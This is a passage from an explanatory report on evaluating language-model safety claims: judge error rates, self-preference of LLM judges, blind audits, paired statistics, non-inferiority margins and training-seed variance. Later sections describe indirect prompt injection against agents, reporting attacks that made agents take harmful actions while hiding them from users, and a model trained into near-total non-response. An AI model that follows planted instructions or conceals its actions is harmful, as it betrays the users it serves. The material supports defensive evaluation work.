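| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's criteria | 10.0% | 23.3% | 47.3% |

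The three models rank in the same order under every judge, and the researchers report reversals only among attacks. But the gaps between models vary widely. Qwen3 is about 29 points worse than Llama 2 by keyword matching, 13 by the model judge and three by the classifier. A tester with a five-point non-inferiority margin would have called Qwen3 no worse than Llama 2 using the classifier, and clearly worse using either of the other judges.

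The 2.7% rate is uncertain because nobody has checked this Qwen3 judge against independent human labels in this setting, and the same model helped create some of the other attacks. The two procedures also differed in which responses they assessed. When an attack produced several responses, keyword matching counted a success if any of them lacked a refusal phrase, while the classifier was given only one response, picked by a separate scoring model. Nguyen and colleagues tested three small models on 50 requests, ran the full experiment once and do not claim statistical significance. Even so, keyword matching is wrong to count the translated requests as successes, since they plainly provide no harmful help.

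### What a judge's errors do to the score

A judge can make two kinds of error. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it labels harmful, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmful by mistake. Let a be the true share of harmful responses. The judge correctly flags TPR × a of all responses. It also flags some of the harmless ones, which make up 1 − a of the total, and this adds FPR × (1 − a). The expected score is therefore

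expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Two models with the same a can get different scores if the judge's error rates differ between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. One system shows an attack success rate of 46% and the other 60%. These figures imply the following error rates:

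- For the first system, TPR is 0.76 and FPR is 0.16, so the score is 0.38 + 0.08 = 46%.
- For the second, TPR is 0.90 and FPR is 0.30, so the score is 0.45 + 0.15 = 60%.

A report that gave only the judge's accuracy would show the same 80% for both systems and hide the cause of the gap.

Good models fail much less often than that, and when failures are rare, false positives cause most of the error in the measured harm rate. Suppose the company's model and GPT-4o both give harmful answers to 5% of requests, and the judge catches 90% of them for each model. It wrongly flags 1% of GPT-4o's harmless answers and 4% of the company's. GPT-4o's expected measured rate is 4.5% + 0.95%, or about 5.5%, and the company's is 4.5% + 3.8%, or 8.3%. The company's model looks about 50% more dangerous than GPT-4o, although the two are equally safe. The judge is still right about more than 95% of each model's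 responses, which most readers would consider excellent.

Missed harm affects the score much less than false positives do. When 5% of answers are actually harmful, a one-point rise in the false positive rate raises the score by 0.95 percentage points, while a one-point rise in the true positive rate raises it by only 0.05.

A tester who knows both error rates can solve the equation for a:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

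The corrected rate is (8.3% − 4%) / (90% − 4%) = 5% for the company's model and (5.45% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 5% for GPT-4o. The correction is accurate only if the estimated error rates are. If the tester estimated the company's FPR at 3% instead of 4%, the corrected rate would be 6.1%, an error that exceeds the one-point margin. If the estimated FPR is higher than the measured score, the corrected rate is negative, a sign that the estimates are too rough to use.

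Gao recommends the simpler correction of multiplying the score by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful. This removes the false positives but does not add back the harmful responses that the judge missed. Precision also depends on what share of all responses are harmful, so a value from one test can be badly wrong for another. The HarmBench classifier had a precision of 83.5% on Gao's responses, nearly half of which were harmful. If its TPR and FPR stayed the same for a model with a true harmful rate of 5%, that model would score about 20%. Multiplying by 83.5% would reduce this only to 17%.

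There is good evidence that judges' error rates differ between the models they grade. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models. *MultiBreak* (2026), a test set of multi-turn jailbreaks, reports especially low agreement between a GPT judge and human raters on responses from DeepSeek and Qwen3 models. Two newer judges differed by about 30% in the success rates they gave for models from those families.

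*A Coin Flip for Safety* compares four judges with more than 6,000 human labels, covering four open models and five attacks. On data with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were often close to 50% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the response. For plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and 58% on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma. But the raters saw only responses that another judge had already flagged, which excluded the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. The study therefore shows that judges do badly on hard cases, a narrower finding than its title suggests. It included no hosted models, so it can't show how the judges' errors on GPT-4o would compare.

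False positives also accumulate over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, a best-of-50 test will count about 39.5% of requests as successes even if the model never gives a harmful answer. In an example *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports, the attack that relied on the most attempts looked best before correction for precision and was worst afterward. In a best-of-K test, a person should confirm at least one harmful response before a request counts as a success.

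### GPT-4 as contestant and judge

Many testers who compare a model with GPT-4o also use GPT-4o to judge the answers, as DeepSeek did for its R1 model. This would be unfair if GPT-4o showed self-preference, which is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers, or those of related models, too favourably relative to other models' answers.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) criticizes earlier studies for measuring only how much higher a judge scored its own answers, since those answers may have been better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with independently checkable answers and found that much of stronger models' apparent favouritism towards their own answers was justified. The unjustified part appeared mainly on tasks the judge itself had got wrong.

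A stricter control reduces the effect further. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions on which a judge's own answer was worse than a rival's. They measured how often the judge still preferred its own answer, then replaced that answer with a similarly inferior one from another model and measured again. About 90% of the measured self-preference persisted after the replacement, which suggests that most of it comes from uncertainty on hard questions. With this control, GPT-4 showed no self-preference on news summaries, but some models still did on some tasks. The tests also differ from most safety judging, because they asked the judge to choose between two answers rather than label one at a time.

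Yes-or-no grading is closer to safety testing. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models decide whether answers met specific criteria. When the criteria were tests of computer code, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as that of unrelated models. The ratio is large partly because GPT-5 rarely misjudged other models' code. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, GPT-5 overrated itself by about four points relative to a panel of judges. Some other judges were harder on themselves than on unrelated models. The bias was worse for criteria that describe a fault than for those that describe a merit, and a safety criterion such as "gives harmful help" describes a fault.

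Little direct evidence exists on whether judges favour models from their own families when labelling safety, and so far it shows no general pattern. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, compares failure rates under several judges and finds no strong sign that they do. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro when used as the only judge. It was also the least stable judge and agreed least with human raters.

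*MHSafeEval* (2026), on mental-health conversations, compares harm labels from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The two judges agreed on 60% of GPT-3.5's responses and 62% of Gemini 2.5's. The paper argues that this is evidence against self-preference, which it says would have raised agreement on OpenAI's models. That seems backwards, because if only one judge were lenient with OpenAI's models, the two should agree less often about them. The similar rates don't show much either way, and agreement of about 60% on a yes-or-no question is a bigger concern than favouritism.

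If GPT-4o does judge its own answers more leniently, the bias works against the company, so a tie is stronger evidence for the company's model. But the company may have fine-tuned its model on text that GPT-4o wrote, as many developers of open models do, and the judge might then favour both models. Bias is also a concern when the judge is related to the company's model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, describes a conflict of interest when a model or a close relative evaluates safety-filtered versions of itself. A company that fine-tunes a Llama model and judges it with Llama Guard, which Meta built from Llama, is close to that situation.

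*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests using a judge from a model family that is not being tested, but warns that overlapping training data may preserve some of the bias. For a comparison of a Llama model with GPT-4o, this suggestion would rule out judges from both Meta and OpenAI. Another option is a panel of judges from several families. In Pombal and colleagues' experiments, panels reduced self-preference but did not remove it. Panels help less when all the judges share a weakness, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges were nearly unanimous but still disagreed with the human raters.

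### A blind audit of both models

The best remedy is to have people check a sample of the judge's labels for each model without knowing which model wrote each response. The tester mixes the responses, with model and company names removed, and gives them to at least two raters, who apply the written criterion for harm. A third person settles disagreements. Raters may still recognize a model by its style, so the tester also asks them to guess which model wrote each response and reports how often they were right.

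Raters should read every response to the end. In an audit of 80 responses that had misled judges, Gao's two annotators agreed on 75. All five disputed responses turned out to be harmful, and in two of them a polite refusal at the start had also misled one of the annotators.

Simply drawing 100 responses at random from each model wastes most of the raters' time. At a true rate of 5%, only about five would be harmful, too few to estimate how often the judge misses harm. Checking only the flagged responses is cheaper but reveals nothing about the misses. The tester should check all or most of the flagged responses and a random sample of the rest. Here is how that might work for 1,000 responses from each model, using the earlier low-rate example:

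| | Company's model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Responses the judge flagged | 83 | 55 |
| Flagged responses that raters confirmed as harmful | 45 | 45 |
| Unflagged responses checked | 200 of 917 | 200 of 945 |
| Harmful responses found among those checked | 1 | 1 |
| Estimated harmful responses the judge missed | about 5 | about 5 |
| Estimated true rate | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Judge's TPR | about 90% | about 90% |
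| Judge's FPR | about 4% | about 1% |

The judge's scores differed by 2.8 points, and the audit removes that difference. The audited rates are still somewhat uncertain, because each harmful response found among the 200 stands for about five in the full set. The estimated rate for the company's model would have been 4.5% if the raters had found none and 5.4% if they had found two. With a margin of one point, the tester should check more than 200 responses.

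The company should publish the last two rows separately for each model, because averaging across the models would hide the difference that caused the trouble. Nguyen and colleagues recommend also stating who the raters were, what instructions they had, whether they knew which model they were rating and how they resolved disagreements. They add that the sample should cover the languages and types of harm in the test. A claim about French customers therefore needs French-speaking raters and separate error rates for French.

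## Deciding whether a measured difference is real

Suppose the company sends 400 harmful requests to both its model and GPT-4 and takes one response to each request from each model. People check every label, so judge error doesn't affect the results. The company's model gives harmful answers to 24 requests (6.0%), and GPT-4 gives harmful answers to 20 (5.0%). The company wants to claim that its model is no worse than GPT-4, and it set a non-inferiority margin of two percentage points before the test.

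The four extra failures may be due to chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same prompt differently each time, from data noise, which comes from which prompts happened to be sampled. A tester can measure prediction noise by running the same prompts again. Data noise doesn't matter if the claim is only about these 400 requests, but the company's claim is about its customers' requests, of which the 400 are a sample.

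### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

Both models answered the same requests, so the tester can sort the requests by which model failed.

| | GPT-4 harmful | GPT-4 safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's model harmful | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Company's model safe | 12 | 364 | 376 |
| Total | 20 | 380 | 400 |

The difference between the models comes entirely from the 28 requests on which only one of them failed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the uncertainty from these paired results instead of from the two totals. With b = 16, c = 12 and n = 400:

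difference = (b − c) / n = 1.0 percentage point

standard error = √[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / √n ≈ 1.32 points

The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −1.6 to +3.6 points. If the tester repeated the test many times with new requests, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. This interval includes zero, so the company's model could be somewhat safer than GPT-4 or considerably less safe.

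A reader can't calculate this interval from the two totals alone. If the models had shared 18 failures instead of eight, the same totals would give −0.4 to +2.4, and if they had shared none, −2.2 to +4.2. The company should therefore publish all four counts, or better, the label for every prompt.

McNemar's test uses the same 28 requests. If neither model were more prone to fail, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 12 would occur about 57% of the time. This probability is the p-value, 0.57, which is far above the usual threshold of 0.05. For the p-value to fall below 0.05, the split would have had to be at least 20 to 8, a difference of three points. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes a one-sided version that tests only for deterioration. Its p-value here is 0.29, so it doesn't detect a difference either.

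### No significant difference is not equivalence

The company could truthfully report "no significant difference" between its model and GPT-4, but that wouldn't show that the models are equally safe. If the company's model failed on three of 20 prompts and GPT-4 failed on none, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.25. The gap of 15 percentage points would not be significant because 20 prompts are too few to detect it. Accepting such a result as proof of equal safety would give vendors a reason to run smaller tests.

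A non-inferiority test starts by assuming that the company's model is worse by at least the margin, instead of assuming that there is no difference. We reject that assumption only if the upper limit for the difference is below the margin. At a one-sided 5% level, the upper limit is 1.0 + 1.645 × 1.32, or about 3.2 points. The margin is two points, so the test doesn't show that the company's model is no worse, but it doesn't show that the model is worse either. The sample of 400 prompts was too small to settle the question.

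A statistically significant difference can also be small enough to count as equivalence. *NOLLI* (2026) compares models' scores on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles, with an equivalence margin of ten points. McNemar's test found a difference for four of the 12 models, but it was never more than 4.8 points, so those models' scores in the two languages still counted as equivalent. A ten-point margin may be reasonable for puzzles, but it would be far too wide for harmful answers, since a model that failed on 15% of requests could pass as no worse than GPT-4 even if GPT-4 failed on only 5%.

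The company could also report the tightest margin that the data support, such as that its model is at most 3.2 points worse than GPT-4, with 95% confidence, and let customers decide whether that is good enough. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports its tightest supported margin for a different kind of measurement.

Few developers seem to meet this standard. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original. None came with a numerical margin stated in advance or with the individual results for the tasks behind it. Readers therefore couldn't check the claims, though Singh doesn't call any of them false. The sample is small and concerns capability rather than safety.

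### How many prompts the claim needs

The number of prompts depends on the margin m and on d, the share of prompts on which only one model fails. Singh gives this formula:

n = [(1.645 + 0.842) / m]² × d

The value 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5% level, and 0.842 to 80% power, which here means an 80% chance of showing that the model is no worse if there is no true difference. With the example's margin of 0.02 and 7% disagreement, the company needs about 1,080 prompts.

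| Margin | Prompts needed at 7% disagreement |
|---|---|
| 5 points | about 170 |
| 3 points | about 480 |
| 2 points | about 1,080 |
| 1 point | about 4,330 |

The shopping assistant's maker promised a margin of one point, which requires more than ten times the 400 fraud requests in its test set. The maker can write more prompts or accept a wider margin.

These numbers are optimistic because they apply only if there is no true difference. If the company's model is really one point worse than GPT-4, it is only one point from the edge of the two-point margin, and the test needs about 4,300 prompts instead of 1,080. The formula is right for a claim of "no worse", but Singh also presents it as one for two-sided equivalence, which requires showing that the model is neither worse nor better by more than the margin. For two-sided equivalence, 1,080 prompts give only about 60% power, and 80% power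 requires about 1,500.

Taking several responses per prompt reduces only prediction noise. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one response per question to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. The tester has to average the ten responses to each question first, because treating ten responses to each of 400 prompts as 4,000 independent results makes the interval too narrow. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can turn variation that repeated sampling would have removed into variation between prompts, which repeated sampling can't remove.

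A tester can also add prompts until the answer is clear. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) does this with a two-point margin and warns that a fixed number of prompts chosen by guesswork, such as 200 per dataset, can lead to wrong conclusions. But the statistical method has to allow for the repeated checks. If a tester runs an ordinary test after every batch and stops at the first favourable result, chance alone is more likely to produce one.

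### What zero failures show

Good models often have no failures on a safety test, especially a small one. The usual formula for the standard error of a failure rate p is √[p(1 − p)/n], which is zero when p is zero. A model with no failures in 30 prompts would have a confidence interval from 0% to 0%, even though 30 prompts are too few to rule out a nonzero failure rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, use this case to argue against the formula for test sets with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations with 100 questions, the formula's "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

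A better bound follows from the chance of seeing no failures. If the true rate is p and the prompts are independent, that chance is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a true rate of 10%, a model would get through 30 prompts without a failure about 4% of the time, which is unlikely but quite possible. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance is exactly 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Prompts, with no failures | Upper bound on the true failure rate |
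|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 400 | 0.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which also work when there are some failures. Both are two-sided, and their upper limit for 0 failures out of 30 is slightly higher, at about 11%.

SORRY-Bench has only ten requests in its self-harm category, so a model could pass all ten and still have a true failure rate of about one in four. If the company's model and GPT-4 both get through 30 prompts without a failure, the tie is weak evidence that they are equally safe, since one might fail on almost 10% of such requests and the other on almost none.

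### Translations and variants of the same request

All these calculations assume independent prompts. If the company had made its 400 prompts by translating 80 requests into five languages, they would contain less information than 400 separate requests, because a model that complies with a request in English is more likely to comply with it in French. The same applies to rewordings and to one request wrapped in several jailbreaks.

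Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per group (not the margin), and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different groups) to 1 (identical). When comparing two models, the relevant results are the differences between them on each prompt. With five translations per request and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 3. The 400 prompts then carry about as much information as 133 independent ones, and the interval for the difference widens from [−1.6, +3.6] to about [−3.5, +5.5].

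The effect can be large in real tests. Miller examined Anthropic models' results on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Taking the groups into account made the standard error 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 questions were equivalent to about 700 independent ones. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew sets of 100 mathematics problems for a small open model. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten variants each. In the second case, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. Harmful requests may be more or less alike than mathematics problems, so the company would have to estimate ρ from its own data or from earlier results on the same set.

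Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which correct for grouping when there are many groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that with only a few groups, even the corrected intervals were too narrow. A company that can afford 400 prompts learns more about its overall failure rate from 400 different requests than from ten variants of each of 40 requests. If it needs the variants to get results for each language, it should treat its sample size as 40.

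### Failures hidden by an average

Averaging over benchmarks can hide a failure, just as averaging over categories or languages can. If GPT-4 fails on 5% of the prompts in each of five benchmarks, and the company's model fails on 1% in four of them and 20% in the fifth, its average failure rate is 4.8%, slightly lower than GPT-4's 5%.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics and tested it on 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources. By the end of training, the model gave harmful answers much less often than the original model on SORRY-Bench, but more often on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of 500 prompts with clearly harmful aims. Whether a combined score rises or falls therefore depends on how much weight each source gets. Pooling the prompts weights each source mostly by its number of prompts,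 and two sets from the BeaverTails collection supplied 1,200 of the 1,840.

The company should instead give the difference and its interval for each benchmark, and claim to be no worse overall only if its model is within the margin on every one. This rule is demanding because each benchmark needs enough prompts of its own. However, a vendor that searches 20 categories for a win over GPT-4 can expect to find about one by chance at a one-sided 5% level, even if the models are equally safe in all of them.

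### One checkpoint is not a recipe

So far, the company's model has been fixed, and chance has affected only the prompts and responses. Fine-tuning also involves chance. A random seed, a number that the developer sets or the software picks, determines things like the order of the training examples. Two developers who use the same data and settings but different seeds get different weights.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, a June 2025 study from Canada's National Research Council, measured how much this matters. The researchers fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general collections of instructions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca. Each collection had 14,624 examples, with safety-related questions removed. They trained each model on each collection with five seeds, for five epochs (passes through the data), and saved a copy of the model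 (a checkpoint) after each epoch. Together with a further experiment on Llama's own answers, this produced 150 checkpoints. A checkpoint's score is the share of SORRY-Bench's requests that it fulfilled.

| What the researchers changed | What happened to the score |
|---|---|
| Nothing: they tested the same model five times at temperature 0.7 | It varied, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals |
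| The training seed | In the most extreme case, Llama after four epochs on Dolly, it ranged from 73% to 82% |
| The temperature, from 0 to 0.7 | The average rose for the Llama models, with no clear effect for Mistral |
| The number of epochs | It rose or stayed level as training went on |
| The answers in the training data, replaced with Llama's own | It rose much less than with the original answers |

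The nine-point range amounts to about 40 of the 440 requests. It is the worst case among many, and part of it may come from random sampling of the responses rather than from training. The models are also small. The paper calls them instruction-tuned, but its links lead to versions published without that training, so they may have refused few requests even before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning substantially raised the score for every combination of model and data, so the seed didn't change the study's main finding, but it could easily change a comparison between closer scores. The ranges for the two temperatures overlapped so much that a researcher with one Llama checkpoint might have concluded that a higher temperature made the model safer.

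The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's website. Its score fell on average but also varied widely between seeds. They suspect that OpenAI applies its own safety measures during or after fine-tuning. During the tests, OpenAI flagged their account for "political campaigning", almost certainly because of ten SORRY-Bench prompts about political beliefs. They ran the remaining tests without those prompts.

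*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, a later paper by Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), separates the sources of chance. They trained three one-billion-parameter models from scratch on each of 25 pretraining datasets, then gave two copies of each model the same safety training with the examples in a different order. The pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variation in how often the 150 resulting models failed to refuse jailbreaks, the particular pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety training examples for 19%. Comparing two datasets using one model from each gave the opposite order from the six-model averages 23.4% of the time. A company that fine-tunes an existing open model inherits a single pretraining run, so only the 19% corresponds to chance in its own training. The 19% estimate is rough, with an interval from 11% to 37%, and larger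 models may behave differently.

Results from other training seeds matter if the company claims that its training method preserves safety, or if it retrains the model every month and keeps citing the first test. They are irrelevant if the company's claim is only about the checkpoint it tested and it releases exactly those weights.

Suppose the company trains five checkpoints with different seeds, and they fail on 14, 19, 24, 27 and 36 of the 400 requests, an average of 6.0%. If it had trained only one, it could have reported a failure rate as low as 3.5%, which is better than GPT-4's 5.0%, or as high as 9.0%. For a claim about the method, the sample size is five training runs, however many prompts each one answers. The 95% interval for the method's average failure rate on these prompts is about 3.4% to 8.6%, which doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation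 Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) describes models that can divide the variation in results among its sources. The company could use them to see whether more prompts or more training runs would help most.

The company may well prefer to release the checkpoint that failed only 14 times. That is a sensible choice, but its 3.5% failure rate is probably an underestimate, because a checkpoint can come first partly through luck on these particular prompts. The company should test it again on new prompts and publish that result.

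## Testing security: hijacked agents, insecure code and help with attacks

Suppose the company's checkpoint passes its retest on new fraud prompts, and the shop then lets the assistant read product reviews, look up orders and issue refunds. The tests so far mostly cover users who ask for something harmful. Now a shopper with an honest question may get a bad result because a stranger wrote an instruction into a review. The shop's programmers may also use the model to write the refund page, and that code may be insecure. A customer may use the model to attack another firm's systems. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), part of a series of security tests that Meta publishes, assesses the risks to people who build on a model separately from the help the model gives attackers. A refusal score measures only part of that help and none of the other risks.

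### Text that redirects an agent

A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. In indirect prompt injection, or agent hijacking, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent will read. The user's own request is harmless and gives the model no reason to refuse. A model that always refuses to help with fraud could therefore still follow planted instructions to send a customer's address to a fraudster.

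In *Meta SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to resist instructions planted in untrusted material. They added a separate slot for such material to the model's prompt format and built 19,157 training examples from a public collection of ordinary instructions. Each example has an unrelated instruction planted in the untrusted material, and the training makes the model prefer answering the user's instruction to answering the planted one.

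The researchers then compared the result with the original Llama and with several proprietary models. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Test | Original Llama | Meta SecAlign 70B | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (print a fixed word) | 95.7% | 0.5% | 0% | 1.0% |
| SEP (carry out an extra instruction) | 99.7% | 6.4% | 41.4% | 57.6% |
| TaskTracker (respond to an extra instruction) | 19.6% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
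| CyberSecEval 2 (55 injection prompts) | 52.7% | 1.8% | 20.0% | 10.9% |
| InjecAgent (call a malicious tool) | 53.8% | 0.5% | 22.7% | 0.2% |
| AgentDojo (call a malicious tool) | 14.7% | 1.9% | 20.4% | 0.2% |
| WASP (complete an attacker's task on the web) | 2.4% | 0% | 2.4% | 0% |

Meta SecAlign, the open model, did much better than GPT-4o on four of the seven tests and about equally well on the rest. Compared with Meta SecAlign, GPT-5 followed far more of SEP's extra instructions but called a malicious tool in fewer of AgentDojo's 949 cases (about 2, against about 18). This may be because SEP counts any extra instruction that the model carries out, while AgentDojo counts only malicious actions. AgentDojo is the more relevant test for a shop whose assistant can issue refunds.

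Some of the gaps are also too small to mean much. On the CyberSecEval 2 prompts, one attack succeeded against Meta SecAlign (1.8%) and six succeeded against GPT-5 (10.9%). Even if the prompt that succeeded against Meta SecAlign also succeeded against GPT-5, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.06. WASP's 84 cases combine two user tasks with 42 attacks, so a score of zero is weak evidence.

In the paper's abstract, "commercial-grade performance" refers to how well the model does its work. The abstract separately claims that the model is more secure than several flagship proprietary models, although the introduction combines the two claims by calling it a "commercial-grade robust model". The scores support the security claim for these attacks, but Chen and colleagues say that the comparison with commercial models is not like for like. Meta SecAlign's protection depends on the special slot,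 so an application that pastes reviews into the ordinary user message would lose it. In the two tests that involve calling tools, every model also got a repeat of the user's request after the outside text, a system-level aid that the shop would have to add itself.

Reports of hijacking rates should also give the share of tasks the agent completed, because an agent that does nothing is hard to hijack. In one version of the training, the planted instruction always came at the end of the material. The model learned to ignore the last instruction it saw, even when the user had written it, and often returned an empty reply. No AgentDojo attack succeeded against this model, but it completed only 15.5% of the users' tasks. When the researchers moved about half of the planted instructions to the beginning, the resulting model completed 84.5% of the tasks, and 1.9% of attacks succeeded.

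The paper also includes a stronger attack, in which software uses the model's weights to search for text that will hijack it. This attack succeeded on 47.3% of the AlpacaFarm cases against Meta SecAlign, compared with 98.1% against the original Llama. The researchers call this attacker unrealistically strong, which is fair for a hosted model but less so for one whose weights anyone can download. In a later test, people who adapted their attacks to each model found ways to hijack Meta SecAlign and every other model tested.

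### A competition that hijacked every model

That test was a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.1, three Claude models and Meta SecAlign 70B. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and keep any sign of it out of its final reply, so that the user wouldn't notice. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model.

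Attacks succeeded in between 0.5% of attempts (against Claude Opus 4.5) and 8.5% (against Gemini 2.5 Pro). The GPT and Claude families did notably better than the rest, and the four open-weight models, including Meta SecAlign, were generally less robust. This result is less favourable to Meta SecAlign than the comparison with GPT-5 in its own paper. However, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning, while the competition turned its reasoning off.

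A company's claim to match a proprietary model on this measure may be weaker than it sounds, because the standard varies by a factor of 17 depending on the reference model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest of the 13 models to hijack, so the developer of any open model in the competition could truthfully claim that it was more secure than a leading proprietary model. The competition included neither GPT-4 nor GPT-4o, so its results can't support a claim about either.

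Participants hijacked even the best-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.5, in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, though only one attempt in 200 worked. Successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. The shop can therefore learn little from a rate per attempt unless it also knows how many people will try.

These rates do not predict how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which real attackers seldom do. They also chose which models to attack, so some models drew more effort than others, although Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between a model's rate and the number of people who attacked it. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, and Anthropic's models ranked first. The organizers hid the models'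 names from participants, which limited one source of bias.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes from the same data that hijacking remains an unsolved problem for every frontier model, but that the differences between models are large enough to help a buyer choose. An agent that is harder to hijack than GPT-5 may therefore still be unsafe to run unsupervised with a refund tool.

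### Old attacks and new ones

Most companies can't organize a competition, so they run a fixed list of known attacks. CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 shows that such a list can miss weaknesses. The agency planted attacks in the emails, calendar entries and documents of a simulated office, choosing the most effective of 31 public attacks for each combination of model, attacker's aim and type of material. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2, so a company that stopped there would have reported a perfect score. CAISI then had an automated system develop new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the US models, which had their public filters on. This ranking is tentative because the adaptive test covered only one attacker's aim and one type of material, with five runs per model.

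A fixed list of attacks becomes outdated, as *CyberSecEval 2* shows. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024) reports that when Meta published the suite in April 2024, between 26% and 41% of its injection tests succeeded against each model tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. Only 1.8% succeeded against Meta SecAlign, which is real progress against those attacks but doesn't measure how the model would do against attacks invented since. Gray Swan has kept repeating its competition with this problem in mind, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in April, June, July and August 2026.

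Test results also depend on which model the attacks were first successful against. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the others 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A test built from attacks that beat a weak model will therefore make a robust reference model look almost invulnerable, just as choosing prompts that one model failed on skews a comparison.

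The competition's public data would make this bias extreme. To limit misuse, the organizers released 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL and failed on every closed model. These attacks are useful for studying defences, but the way they were selected would decide the result of any comparison between an open model and GPT-5. A fair test requires the same effort to develop attacks against each model.

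### Vulnerable code from honest requests

Refusals are irrelevant when the shop's own programmers ask for a refund page, because the risk is code that works but is vulnerable.

Meta's first suite, *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), tested for insecure code with 189 rules that detect 50 known insecure practices. Meta used the rules to find bad examples in open-source projects, turned those into prompts, and checked whether a model repeated the mistake when completing code or writing it from an instruction. Such rules are easy to run and let Meta give Llama and GPT models the same test, but they only recognize patterns that somebody has listed. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) notes that the suite's detector found 79% of the insecure code that people found by hand. A different rule-based tool did far worse on code from GitHub Copilot, finding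 the weakness it was checking for in 18% of samples, while manual inspection found it in 74%.

The rules also don't check whether the code works. A model that returned an empty function every time would get a perfect security score, just as the agent with empty replies did.

Santos de Moura and colleagues avoid both problems by running the code. They used CWEval, a set of 119 short programming tasks in five languages. Each task involves an operation where security matters, such as writing a user's input to a log, but the instructions don't mention security. One test checks that the program works, and another feeds it an attack and checks how it behaves. The researchers collected 100 programs per task from each of 32 models, from GPT-4o (2024-05-13) to GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2, or 380,800 programs in total.

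Their main measure is the functionality-security gap:

gap = share of programs that work − share that work and are also secure

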